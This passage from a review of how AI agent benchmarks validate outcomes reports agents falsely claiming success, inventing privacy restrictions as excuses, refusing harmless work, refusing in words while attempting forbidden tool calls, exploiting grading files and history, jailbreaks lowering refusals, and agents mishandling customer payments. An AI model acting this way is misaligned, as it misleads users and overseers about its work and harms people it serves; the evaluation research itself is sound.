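Advani labeled the failures using text patterns. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only the second kind of phrase, and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither. A human check of 200 runs agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time (kappa 0.86), but it left out the ambiguous cases.

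Text patterns were unnecessary for AppWorld, because its agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Some agent designs always recorded "success", so Advani excluded them. Among the remaining 1,879 failures with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes. The models behind these agents, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much older than those in the τ²-bench runs, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

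### Can a judge detect a false success?

Advani asked judges whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were, and converted each reply into a suspicion score. The measure of success was AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It has a simpler interpretation. Pick one run from each of two groups at random, here a false success and a true success, with suspicion scores x_F and x_S. AUROC is the chance that the false success looks more suspicious, with ties counting as half:

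$$\text{AUROC} = P(x_F > x_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(x_F = x_S)$$

A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5.

On a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs, the best score across five judge models and five kinds of prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's last message. The prompts included a checklist and an instruction to review the conversation turn by turn. In a further test, three of the judges received the benchmark's full specification, including the expected actions, and the best score was 0.63, so lack of information about the task was not the main problem.

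Confident language appears to explain much of this. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than those that admitted failure.

Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. They count words and pairs of words, give less weight to common ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. On τ²-bench tasks that were not in the training data, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83. If reviewers had time to read a tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes by reading the ones it flagged, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

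On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's requests to the apps, such as fetching a basket or placing an order. Their best AUROC was 0.54, while a classifier trained on the same requests reached 0.95. The low score is weaker evidence against judges than it appears, because the classifier had learned to separate false successes from honest failures, while the judges were asked whether the task was completed. All 200 runs had failed, half in each way, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with the same confidence, would have scored exactly 0.5.

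### How well do the findings hold up?

The τ²-bench labels depend partly on the wording of the last message, which the classifier also reads. By definition, every false success includes a claim that the task is complete, but a true success doesn't have to, so the classifier can benefit from detecting that claim. The phrases it relies on most include "has been" and "successfully", which also appear in the labelling patterns.

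Advani tested this by removing the 30 most useful terms, which lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and by removing the last message from the training text, which still gave an AUROC of 0.92. In the first test, and apparently the second, the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier might have recognised tasks that agents usually fail. A stricter test would use new tasks and limit the true successes to those that also end with a claim of completion.

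A second weakness in the judges' scores is that some of their apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark. Advani treats the benchmark's verdict as the truth, but Cuadron and colleagues found τ²-bench tasks whose annotations were wrong. If an agent issued the correct refund but a faulty annotation failed the run, a judge that accepted the agent's claim of success would be right but marked wrong. The human check doesn't resolve this, because it covered how the agent had ended the conversation, not whether the benchmark's verdict was correct.

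The judges were also fairly old. They were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the agents they judged included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A newer judge might do better, as GPT-5.2 did at rejecting failures in the tests by Rosset and colleagues. These five models were poor at the task, but the study leaves open whether the best models of late 2026 would be too.

The classifiers, by contrast, work best on the benchmark they were trained on. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69, only slightly above the best judge's 0.64. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 and tested on the newer benchmark reached at most 0.73. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, AUROC recovered to about 0.8. A company could therefore use such a classifier to choose which conversations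 its staff should review, but it would need new labels for each kind of task, which a general judge is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why a judge can do well in one study and badly in another

Rosset and colleagues report that their judge, the Universal Verifier, almost never passes a failed run, while Advani reports judges that can barely tell success from failure. Part of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the evidence. The Universal Verifier compares each claim with screenshots over dozens of calls and is instructed to give the screenshots precedence. Advani's judges read a text log in one call, and on τ²-bench much of that log is the agent's persuasive prose.

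The studies also use different measures, but these can be put on one scale. For a judge that only says "success" or "failure", the definition of AUROC reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}{2}$$

The next table applies this to the error rates from CUAVerifierBench.

| Judge | Labels | FPR | FNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 140 runs | 45% | 24% | 0.66 |
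| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 106 runs, after seeing the verifier's verdict | 60% | 12% | 0.64 |
| Universal Verifier | 140 runs | 1% | 32% | 0.84 |
| Universal Verifier | 106 runs, after seeing the verifier's verdict | 8% | 31% | 0.81 |
| Universal Verifier | 106 runs, before seeing the verifier's verdict | 5% | 62% | 0.67 |

The WebVoyager judge scores about the same as the best of Advani's judges, so the studies agree that a simple judge is weak. The Universal Verifier is clearly better on two sets of labels. It has almost no advantage on the blind labels, because a judge can get a low false positive rate by rejecting most runs.

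A judge's false positive rate also depends on what share of the failures are false successes. Suppose a judge passes 2% of the runs in which the agent admits failure and 50% of the false successes. If 45% of failures are false successes, as in the airline tasks, its false positive rate is 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 50%, or about 24%. If only 3% are, as in telecom, the rate is about 3%. The failures in Advani's τ²-bench test were all false successes, whereas CUAVerifierBench includes every kind of failure that Fara-7B produced. Nobody has yet run the Universal Verifier on a set made up only of false successes, which would be a harder test.

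Even a judge that reads screenshots perfectly can check only what appeared on the agent's screen. A shop's confirmation page may show that a refund was issued but not which card received it. A sent email shows the invoice's file name, but the screenshots don't show whether the file is the corrected version unless the agent opened it. An evaluator could let the judge look up the payment or open the attachment, but would then have to give it access to the right records and explain what they should contain for each task.

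## When does a refusal count as success?

An agent that leaves a task undone may have failed, or it may have acted correctly. For example, if a customer demands a refund that the airline's policy forbids, the agent should not issue one. A refusal is a run in which the agent declines the task, rather than trying and failing or being blocked. A validator has to detect a refusal before anyone can decide whether it deserves credit.

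### Seven ways to leave a task undone

| What happened | Invented example | Evidence needed | Credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmful task | Declines to send a customer an invoice with forged bank details | A label marking the task as harmful, and a trajectory with no harmful action | Yes |
| Refused a harmless task | Declines to send Priya the corrected invoice because it is "sensitive" | A label marking the task as harmless | No |
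| Declined what policy forbids | Tells a customer that their ticket is non-refundable | The policy, the ticket record and the agent's explanation | Yes |
| Asked for clarification | Asks which of two orders to cancel | The request, and a user who can reply | Depends on whether it needed to ask |
| Tried and failed | Can't find the refund form and gives up | Actions towards the goal | No |
| Was blocked | The model provider's filter rejects the request, or the shop demands a password | An error message or a picture of the login page | Not for the outcome, but count it separately |
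| Stopped silently | Opens the order and ends the run | A trajectory that ends without an explanation | No |

In all seven cases the records may end up unchanged, so a state check can't tell the cases apart. The agent's reply may not help either, because an agent can use the same words to refuse to send a forged invoice or a genuine one. Only a label attached to the task beforehand shows which refusal was right.

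When a provider's filter blocks a run, the conversation doesn't show it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that the run then looks like incompetence unless the evaluator keeps the provider's error message. A login wall does appear in the screenshots, so the Universal Verifier can treat it as an uncontrollable failure.

Agents also sometimes give a false reason for stopping. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models routine requests, such as looking up a customer's profile, and made the tool return an empty or garbled result without an error. An honest reply would have said that the system returned no usable data. With an ordinary prompt, agents blamed a restriction that didn't exist in one of 396 runs. When the prompt also told them to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). One agent told a user that privacy protocols prevented access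 to a patient's allergies.

A validator that read only this reply would record a refusal, so nobody would repair the tool. The validator has to compare the reply with what the tool returned and with the policy the agent was given. The models were from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, so the rate may differ for current agents.

### The agent that does nothing

In an example from Zhu's slides, an airline customer asks an agent to cancel and refund a ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable, and refuses. τ-bench's annotation for such a task lists no changes, so the annotated end state is simply the database as it stood before the run, D₀. The state check becomes

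$$\text{pass} \iff D = D_0$$

Anything that leaves the database alone will pass, as these invented runs show.

| What the agent does | Database | State check | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket and explains that it is non-refundable | Unchanged | Pass | Yes |
| Stops without a word | Unchanged | Pass | No |
| Refuses without looking up the ticket | Unchanged | Pass | No |
| Promises a refund but issues none | Unchanged | Pass | No |
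| Cancels the ticket and refunds it | Changed | Fail | No |

The do-nothing agent passed 38% of airline tasks (about 19 of 50) and 6% of shop tasks (about 7 of 115). Zhu and colleagues compare the airline figure with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, although Zhu's slides attribute the 35% to o3-mini-high. The do-nothing agent's lead is less than two tasks and means little by itself. The bigger problem is that nobody can tell which tasks make up the 35%. They could all be among the 19 that an agent passes by doing nothing or all among the other 31, and those would be very different agents. Reporting results for the two groups separately would show how many passes came from each.

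τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at a task. An inconsistent agent's score falls as k rises, but the do-nothing agent still gets 38%, so this stricter measure makes it look even better.

Zhu and colleagues call the fault a failure of task validity in their introduction but count it under outcome validity in their detailed assessment. Either can be right, depending on what the task includes. If the task is only to leave the database in the correct state, the agent completed it without having the ability it was meant to test, which is a failure of task validity. If the task also includes telling the customer why, the agent didn't complete it and the validator wrongly passed it, which is a failure of outcome validity.

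A better validator would have to check for things the agent must do. τ²-bench's written assertions about what the agent should not do don't help, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them. Code could search the trajectory for a lookup of the ticket before the final reply, which would fail both the silent agent and the one that refused without checking. An LLM judge could then check whether the agent told the customer that the ticket was non-refundable, which would catch an agent that falsely promised a refund.

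The evaluator can also check refusals without a judge by writing each task twice, once with a non-refundable ticket and once with a refundable one, and giving credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that does nothing or refuses everything scores zero. An agent that handles both tickets correctly but falsely promises a refund for the non-refundable one would still pass, so the judge's question remains useful.

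Validators that require a refusal can also be too strict. When Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy, the rubric required it to refuse the change. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared once the policy explicitly stated that it was intended to prevent any route to a modification. The rubric had apparently enforced a rule that the agent's instructions did not make clear.

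Running an agent that does nothing takes very little effort and would expose many of these faults. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to publish the score of a trivial agent, but of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA included such a score, with a search engine as the trivial agent. They found that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the tasks on WebArena.

### How AgentHarm separates refusal from inability

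An agent that does nothing on a harmful task looks safe, even if it was simply unable to do the task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed to distinguish agents that refuse to do harm from those that are incapable of it. It has 110 explicitly malicious tasks, or 440 with variants such as added hints. In one, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools are imitations, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

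AgentHarm reports several measures:

- The harm score shows how much of the task the agent completed. For the passport, code checks whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order, and wrote to the right address. An LLM judge checks only whether the email asks for the passport described. An agent that meets some of these criteria gets partial credit.
- The refusal rate comes from a second judge, which reads every message the agent wrote.
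- The non-refusal score is the average harm score over the runs without a refusal.
- Each task also has a harmless twin, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows whether the agent can do work of this kind.

If refused runs earn nothing, the harm score H depends on the refusal rate r and the non-refusal score s:

$$H = (1 - r)\,s$$

For example, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of the tasks when the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass refusals. It scored 84.2% on the rest, and multiplying that by the 86.4% of tasks it did not refuse gives its reported harm score of 72.7%.

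A low harm score can therefore come from frequent refusals or from a lack of ability. The next table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as tested in 2024 without a jailbreak, with two invented agents. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks and one minus the harm score, a measure used in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026).

| Agent | Harm score | Refusal rate | Score on harmless twins | Combined |
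|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 82% | 0.84 |
| Tries everything but usually fails | 13.5% | 0% | 14% | 0.24 |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Harm score alone doesn't distinguish Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the incompetent agent, and it ranks the do-nothing agent as the safest. But the incompetent agent would become dangerous as soon as its abilities improved, while Claude was already able to do the harmful tasks. With the jailbreak, Claude's refusals fell to 16.7% and its harm score rose to 68.7%. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless ones.

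When a user asked for a post encouraging self-harm, GPT-4o sometimes made an initial tool call and then wrote a post discouraging it. Such a run gets a low harm score, but it may not contain any message that a judge would call a refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues also acknowledge that their grading can mark down an agent that reasonably asks for more information.

Harmless versions of harmful tasks are just as important for testing safeguards. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* found that every added defence it tested made agents refuse many more harmless tasks. Scores on the tasks that agents didn't refuse suggest that much of the resulting drop in performance came from refusals rather than failed attempts. Developers now report results on both harmful and harmless tasks too. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refused malicious coding and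 computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with harmless security work.

### Refusing halfway, or only in words

AgentHarm counts a run as refused if a refusal appears at any point, as *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains. An agent that refuses immediately therefore gets the same label as one that stops after doing most of the damage. Under the judge's instructions, which *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces, messages that only report missing information or a technical problem don't count as refusals.

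Late refusals are common enough to need their own category. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) separated immediate from delayed refusals and found that long contexts increased the proportion of delayed ones, especially for Grok 4 Fast. In *SEAM* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer screen, no run refused on the instruction alone, even when the user had stated the harm. Agents opened the item and the form, and some stopped once the page confirmed what the user had told them. A detector that checked only the first reply would have found no refusals in those runs.

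An agent can behave well even if it refuses only partway through a task. In a case from *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), an agent gathered public background on a person and saved some notes, then refused to create a false identity and email the person a suspicious link. The preparation did little harm by itself. In such cases, an evaluator can record the actions that came before the refusal and grade them separately.

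It is worse when an agent refuses in words and acts anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to simulated records in fields such as medicine and finance, then asked for data that the rules protected. Among runs where the agent's final message refused and revealed no personal data, they counted those in which it had attempted a forbidden tool call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had done so in 211 of 266 such runs (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7%.

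Separate rates for refusal and harm don't show how often an agent does both in the same run. If an agent refuses in 30% of runs and does harm in 50%, anywhere from none to all of its refusals could occur in harmful runs. Cartagena and Teixeira illustrate the point with rates of 60% and 80% and suggest that the overlap might be near zero, but with those rates it must be at least 40% of runs. Their general point is still right, and the evaluator has to compare what the agent says with what it does in each run.

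Cartagena and Teixeira also found a version of the do-nothing problem. Under a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tools at all in 74% of runs. For every model, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one tool call were free of forbidden ones. They conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from following policy better.

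The narrower comparison may be unfair to Claude because it leaves out runs where the agent declined before using any tool, which is the best response to a harmful request. Legitimate requests could settle the question by showing whether Claude uses tools when it should. The study included some, but it checked only whether agents made forbidden calls, so an agent that did nothing would also pass.

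A model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent with tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open models, both in chat and with tools. Every model refused less often when it had tools and an instruction to act. The refusal rate fell from 93.5% to 78.0% for Gemma-4-12B and from 94.1% to 9.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the drop could come from a change in method, because the researchers used a judge to detect compliance in chat but looked for the relevant tool calls when the models had tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but its behaviour with tools diverged on 52% of the requests it had refused.

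### How often refusal detectors are wrong

The simplest detector searches for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared a list of 31 phrases with a language model trained to recognise refusals, using 200 chat replies labelled by people. *DDOR* (2026) tested a small classifier on 400 replies. Two other studies checked only replies that a detector had flagged. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined 67 flagged by a phrase filter, and *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 500 flagged by a method that combined phrases with a small LLM judge. Some of the counts below are calculated from published percentages.

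| Detector | Study | Refusals missed | Flagged replies that weren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 41 of 94 | 4 of 57 |
| Trained judge | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 7 of 94 | 13 of 100 |
| Small classifier | *DDOR* | 0 of 194 | 6 of 200 |
| Phrase filter | *Refusal Is Not Scored* | Not measured | 4 of 67 |
| Phrases plus small judge | *The Alignment Veto* | Not measured | 136 of 500 |

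Phrase matching mostly errs by missing refusals, because models often decline in indirect language. It can also mistake a real answer for a refusal when the answer contains a stock phrase, which caused all four false alarms in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. The judge in *The Alignment Veto* instead treated answers surrounded by long hedges as refusals. Such differences make it risky to apply a detector's error rate from one study to another. For example, phrase matching agreed with people on 77.5% of replies in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* but on 90.0% in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026).

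Some replies neither answer nor refuse, which makes grading harder. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gave its judge a third category, for replies that deflect the request. The judge agreed with two human reviewers at kappas of 0.89 and 0.93.

These figures come from single replies, but an agent writes many messages. *DDOR*'s classifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 206 replies that weren't refusals, or 2.9%. If a run counted as refused whenever any message was flagged, and the classifier made independent errors at the same rate on each message, a 15-message run without a refusal would have about a 36% chance (1 − 0.971¹⁵) of being wrongly marked as refused. Routine messages such as "Opening the order page" are probably easier to classify, but this rule needs a much more accurate classifier than a rule based only on the last message.

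Cartagena and Teixeira's phrase matching checks only the last message, so it would miss an agent that refused early and was then persuaded to continue. On the messages it did check, it agreed with a GPT-5.2 judge 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the judge classified the message as a refusal and the phrase matching did not. If the judge was right, agents refused in words but acted anyway more often than the published rates show.

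A turn that contains only a tool call has no text for these detectors to check. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) keeps such turns in the denominator when it calculates how often agents refuse in writing. Leaving them out would make agents look more cautious by ignoring the runs in which they acted without comment.

### When a filter stops the run

Some recent models come with separate safety filters that can block a request whatever the model would have done. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 therefore reports cybersecurity results with and without safeguards. The model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests without safeguards, but performed about the same with them. The results without safeguards are more relevant to what the model could do if someone got past the filters, and the results with safeguards to what an ordinary user will experience.

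Claude Fable 5's ranking depended on how evaluators treated refusals. When its safeguards refused a prompt, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered without this help. It was still at or near the top with the older model's answers included, but it dropped significantly where evaluators scored refusals as failures. The questions Fable 5 answered alone aren't a random sample, so a fair comparison would score other models on the same questions.

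In an informal test, *fable5 classifier fpr*, seconds0 found that Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. If those refusals counted as failures, a model that answered every other question correctly would score 64%. This is weak evidence about agents, because the questions were multiple-choice and the provider can adjust the filter at any time.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring, refusals can make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses to help design an attack may look as though it doesn't know how. A run in which the model refuses or deliberately underperforms therefore can't count as evidence of inability. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of one precaution, in which a language model searched a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from such tests for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance.

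### Three success rates from the same 30 tasks

If an agent is given 30 tasks and completes 18, refuses 6 and fails 6, its success rate depends on how the evaluator treats the refusals.

| Refusals are | Calculation | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 18/30 | 60% | How often does a user get what they asked for? |
| Excluded | 18/24 | 75% | When the agent takes on a task, how often does it complete it? |
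| Correct | 24/30 | 80% | How often does the agent respond properly, if every refusal was right? |

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. A second agent that completes 20 tasks, refuses none and fails 10 scores 67% under all three rules. It beats the first agent if refusals count as failures and loses under the other two rules.

Two of the rules also reward an agent for refusing more. If refusals are excluded, the first agent could have raised its rate to 18 out of 18, or 100%, by refusing the six tasks it failed. If refusals count as correct, an agent can score 100% by refusing everything. Counting refusals as failures removes this incentive, but if six of the tasks are harmful, a perfect agent would refuse them and could score no more than 80%.

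Excluding technical failures can distort results in the same way. Singh dropped runs that ended in errors, which removed 57 of the 120 runs by Llama 3.1 8B. In 47 of the remaining 63 runs (74.6%), the model presented the broken tool's output as a real result. Those 47 runs are 39% of the original 120. Both percentages are correct, but readers need the number of excluded runs to interpret them.

If someone has labelled in advance which tasks the agent should refuse, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single rule. Suppose the 30 runs divide like this:

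| | Completed | Refused | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it should do | 17 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Tasks it should refuse | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

The agent responded properly in 21 runs (70%), completing 17 tasks and correctly refusing 4. This overall rate differs from all three rates above. The agent completed 71% of the tasks it should do and wrongly refused 8% of them. It refused 67% of the tasks it should refuse. Of the two it didn't refuse, it completed one and tried but failed to complete the other, which a state check might count as a refusal. With only six tasks in that group, a different result in one run would change the 67% by 17 percentage points.

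## How can a validator itself be tested?

An evaluator can test a validator as engineers test other software, by giving it runs whose true outcome is already known. If it fails a run that did the task, or passes one that didn't, the same fault will distort real scores. A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Run a known correct solution. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the validator rejects good work.
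2. Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes, the benchmark gives credit for no work, as τ-bench did on 38% of its airline tasks.
3. Feed in near misses, which are outcomes with one important thing wrong. Any that pass are false positives.
4. Feed in valid alternatives, which are correct outcomes that differ from the expected one. Any that fail are false negatives.
5. Have two people label a sample of real runs without seeing the validator's verdicts or each other's labels. This can expose both kinds of error, including ones that nobody thought to construct. If the two people disagree, the criteria may be unclear.
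6. Read the logs of surprising passes and failures, such as a weak agent passing a hard task or every agent failing an easy one. They can expose leaked answers, broken tools and faulty tasks.

Anthropic advises developers to write a reference solution for each task, and it defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

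### Testing the refund validator

In the earlier example of order 4821, the customer should get £62.00 back on their card for a kettle. The customer gave two acceptable reasons for cancelling, but the annotation lists only "ordered by mistake".

The table shows the results of testing two validators on invented runs. The exact comparison requires the whole database to match the annotated end state. The loose check is modelled on part of an example refund grader in Anthropic's guide. It requires only a cancelled order and a processed refund of no more than £100.

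| Step | What the agent does | Should it pass? | Exact comparison | Loose check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | Does exactly what the annotation lists | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Do nothing | Ends the run at once | No | Fail | Fail |
| Near miss | Refunds £58.00, leaving out the delivery charge | No | Fail | Pass |
| Near miss | Refunds £62.00 to a different card | No | Fail | Pass |
| Near miss | Refunds correctly but overwrites the delivery address | No | Fail | Pass |
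| Near miss | Refunds correctly but tells the customer to expect £72.00 | No | Pass | Pass |
| Valid alternative | Records the reason as "no longer needed" | Yes | Fail | Pass |

Both validators grade the correct solution and the do-nothing agent correctly, so an evaluator who tested only those two would find no faults. On the near misses and the valid alternative, the exact comparison passes one bad run and fails one good run, while the loose check passes four bad runs.

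The evaluator can fix the exact comparison by accepting either reason and having a person or an LLM judge read the agent's message. After each fix, the evaluator needs to rerun the validator on all the runs, because a fix can introduce a new error, as ignoring the reason field would.

A known correct solution is a weak test of a validator if it comes from the annotation. τ-bench creates its expected end state by replaying the annotated actions, so replaying them again will match even if they break the company's policy. If one of the actions has become impossible, both replays may fail in the same way and still match. It is better to have someone who hasn't seen the annotation solve the task from the customer's request and the policy.

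Each person labelling blind needs the request, the policy, the trajectory, and the database before and after the run. Suppose an agent refunds the card and adds £5 of store credit as an apology. One person might pass this because the customer lost nothing, while the other might fail it because nobody authorised the credit. The evaluator has to find out what the shop allows before deciding whether the validator was wrong. The sample must also include runs that the validator marked as failed, since false negatives only appear among those.

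Some faults appear only in the logs. If every agent fails the refund task, the log may show that the cancellation tool rejects order 4821 whatever the agent does. If an agent passes without ever looking up the order, it may have seen the details in records left from an earlier run. Anthropic found a similar problem in some of its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of previous attempts.

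### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based their checklist on good practices in 17 agent benchmarks, published reports of faults, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. They selected the 17 from 78 candidates, which were benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, along with some that had won awards at academic conferences.

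The checklist has 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. Which outcome items apply to a benchmark depends on its grading method. One item is to check whether the answer key includes every end state a successful agent could reach, and another is to check whether an automatic solver can complete all the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues scored ten of the benchmarks, giving a point for each item met, and ran experiments to measure the effects of the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Seven had no estimate of how much their faults affected scores.

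The item scores show that these totals include every benchmark that missed even one minor item. The table gives the number of items missed by the four benchmarks already discussed, by SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, and by MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions.

| Benchmark | Outcome items missed | Task items missed | Reporting items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 4 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
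| WebArena | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
| GAIA | 0 of 2 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
| OSWorld | 1 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
| SWE-Lancer | 2 of 4 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
| MLE-bench | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 13 |

MLE-bench counts among the seven benchmarks with task faults only because its instructions don't state which versions of its software tools the agent will use. SWE-Lancer missed just two task items, but an agent could score 100% without solving anything because it could access the files used to grade it. The number of missed items is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a score might be. A Berkeley team has also obtained high scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

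The checklist can also miss faults when assessors rely on what a benchmark's developers say. Zhu and colleagues credited both τ-bench and OSWorld with including every acceptable end state, in OSWorld's case because its paper described human verification. Cuadron and colleagues later found acceptable end states missing from τ-bench, and an audit found the same problem in OSWorld's corrected version. Testing the validators with valid alternative end states could have exposed these gaps. Zhu and colleagues also contradicted themselves about WebArena's LLM judge: in their summary they criticised the benchmark for not validating the judge, but in their item scores they gave it credit for doing so.

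The checklist was more useful to Zhu and colleagues for repairing CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the validator searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause. The command could appear in the log without running, so agents could pass without a working attack. This overstated performance by 32.5%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 33% and its introduction describes as an absolute difference. A case where the command was logged but the database did not pause would have been a good near miss to test.

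Trial runs exposed a second fault in CVE-Bench. Agents passed the check for one type of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach the target server directly instead of through the application they were supposed to attack. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%.

### An audit of OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Each task has a script that checks the result. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the scripts for 361 of the tasks on runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

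They first examined every run that the scripts had passed and found no false positives. Two annotators then examined the runs that the scripts had failed. One found 37 false negatives and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

The scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202, and failed about 159. Cui and colleagues overturned a failure only when both annotators agreed, which adds 34 successes. The scripts' false negative rate was therefore

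$$\frac{34}{202 + 34} \approx 14\%$$

and the agent's success rate rises from 55.9% to about 65%. Among the runs that the scripts failed, about one in five had actually succeeded.

Cui and colleagues give three causes, each with an example:

| Cause | Task | What the agent did | Why the script failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script expects one method | Change the Chrome browser's language to Korean | Used typed commands instead of the settings menu | It recognised only the expected method |
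| The list of accepted answers is incomplete | Identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it | Named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg" | It accepted other forms of the name, such as "Mount Hua.jpg" |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Add a column to a table that has columns A and B | Put the new column in D | It checked only column C |

The table task is less clear-cut than the others. A user who wanted a continuous table might reasonably expect the new column to go next to the existing ones and call the script's verdict correct. The better fix is to state the column's position in the instruction, so that annotators don't have to guess.

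The scripts' errors don't affect all agents equally, so adding the same correction to every agent's score would not work. Cui and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which the scripts passed on 22.4% of runs. The precision and recall figures for judges of this agent imply that the scripts rejected between a fifth and just over a quarter of its successful runs.

The two annotators agreed closely on the runs that the scripts had failed. Their counts give a kappa of about 0.93, well above that of the annotators who judged web tasks in CUAVerifierBench. People probably disagree less about whether a file has the right name than about how to judge a purchase on a live website.

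But the annotators in the audit knew the scripts' verdicts, because they examined passes and failures separately. Cui and colleagues were also testing their own LLM-based validator, whose accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.9% when they replaced the scripts' verdicts with human ones. The labels may still be right, but labels from independent annotators who didn't know the verdicts would be more convincing.

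Finding no false positives is good evidence that the scripts rarely pass an agent that didn't produce the requested result, but weaker evidence that they catch side effects. Zhu and colleagues found that the original OSWorld scripts check only the parts of the computer relevant to the task, so a run could pass if the agent also deleted an unrelated file. Annotators who looked only for the requested result would pass that run too.

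### What the logs revealed

Reading logs is slow, so researchers often have a language model search them first. For Princeton's HAL leaderboard, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) recorded 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They searched the logs of only 2,184 runs, from four of the benchmarks, using Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour described in a rubric.

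In τ-bench's flight-booking tasks, they found several agents mishandling money:

- An agent using Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer had a budget of $1,000.
- Another completed a purchase with the wrong credit card and could not reverse it.
- An agent using GPT-5 also charged the wrong payment method.
- An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the instructions allowed $100.

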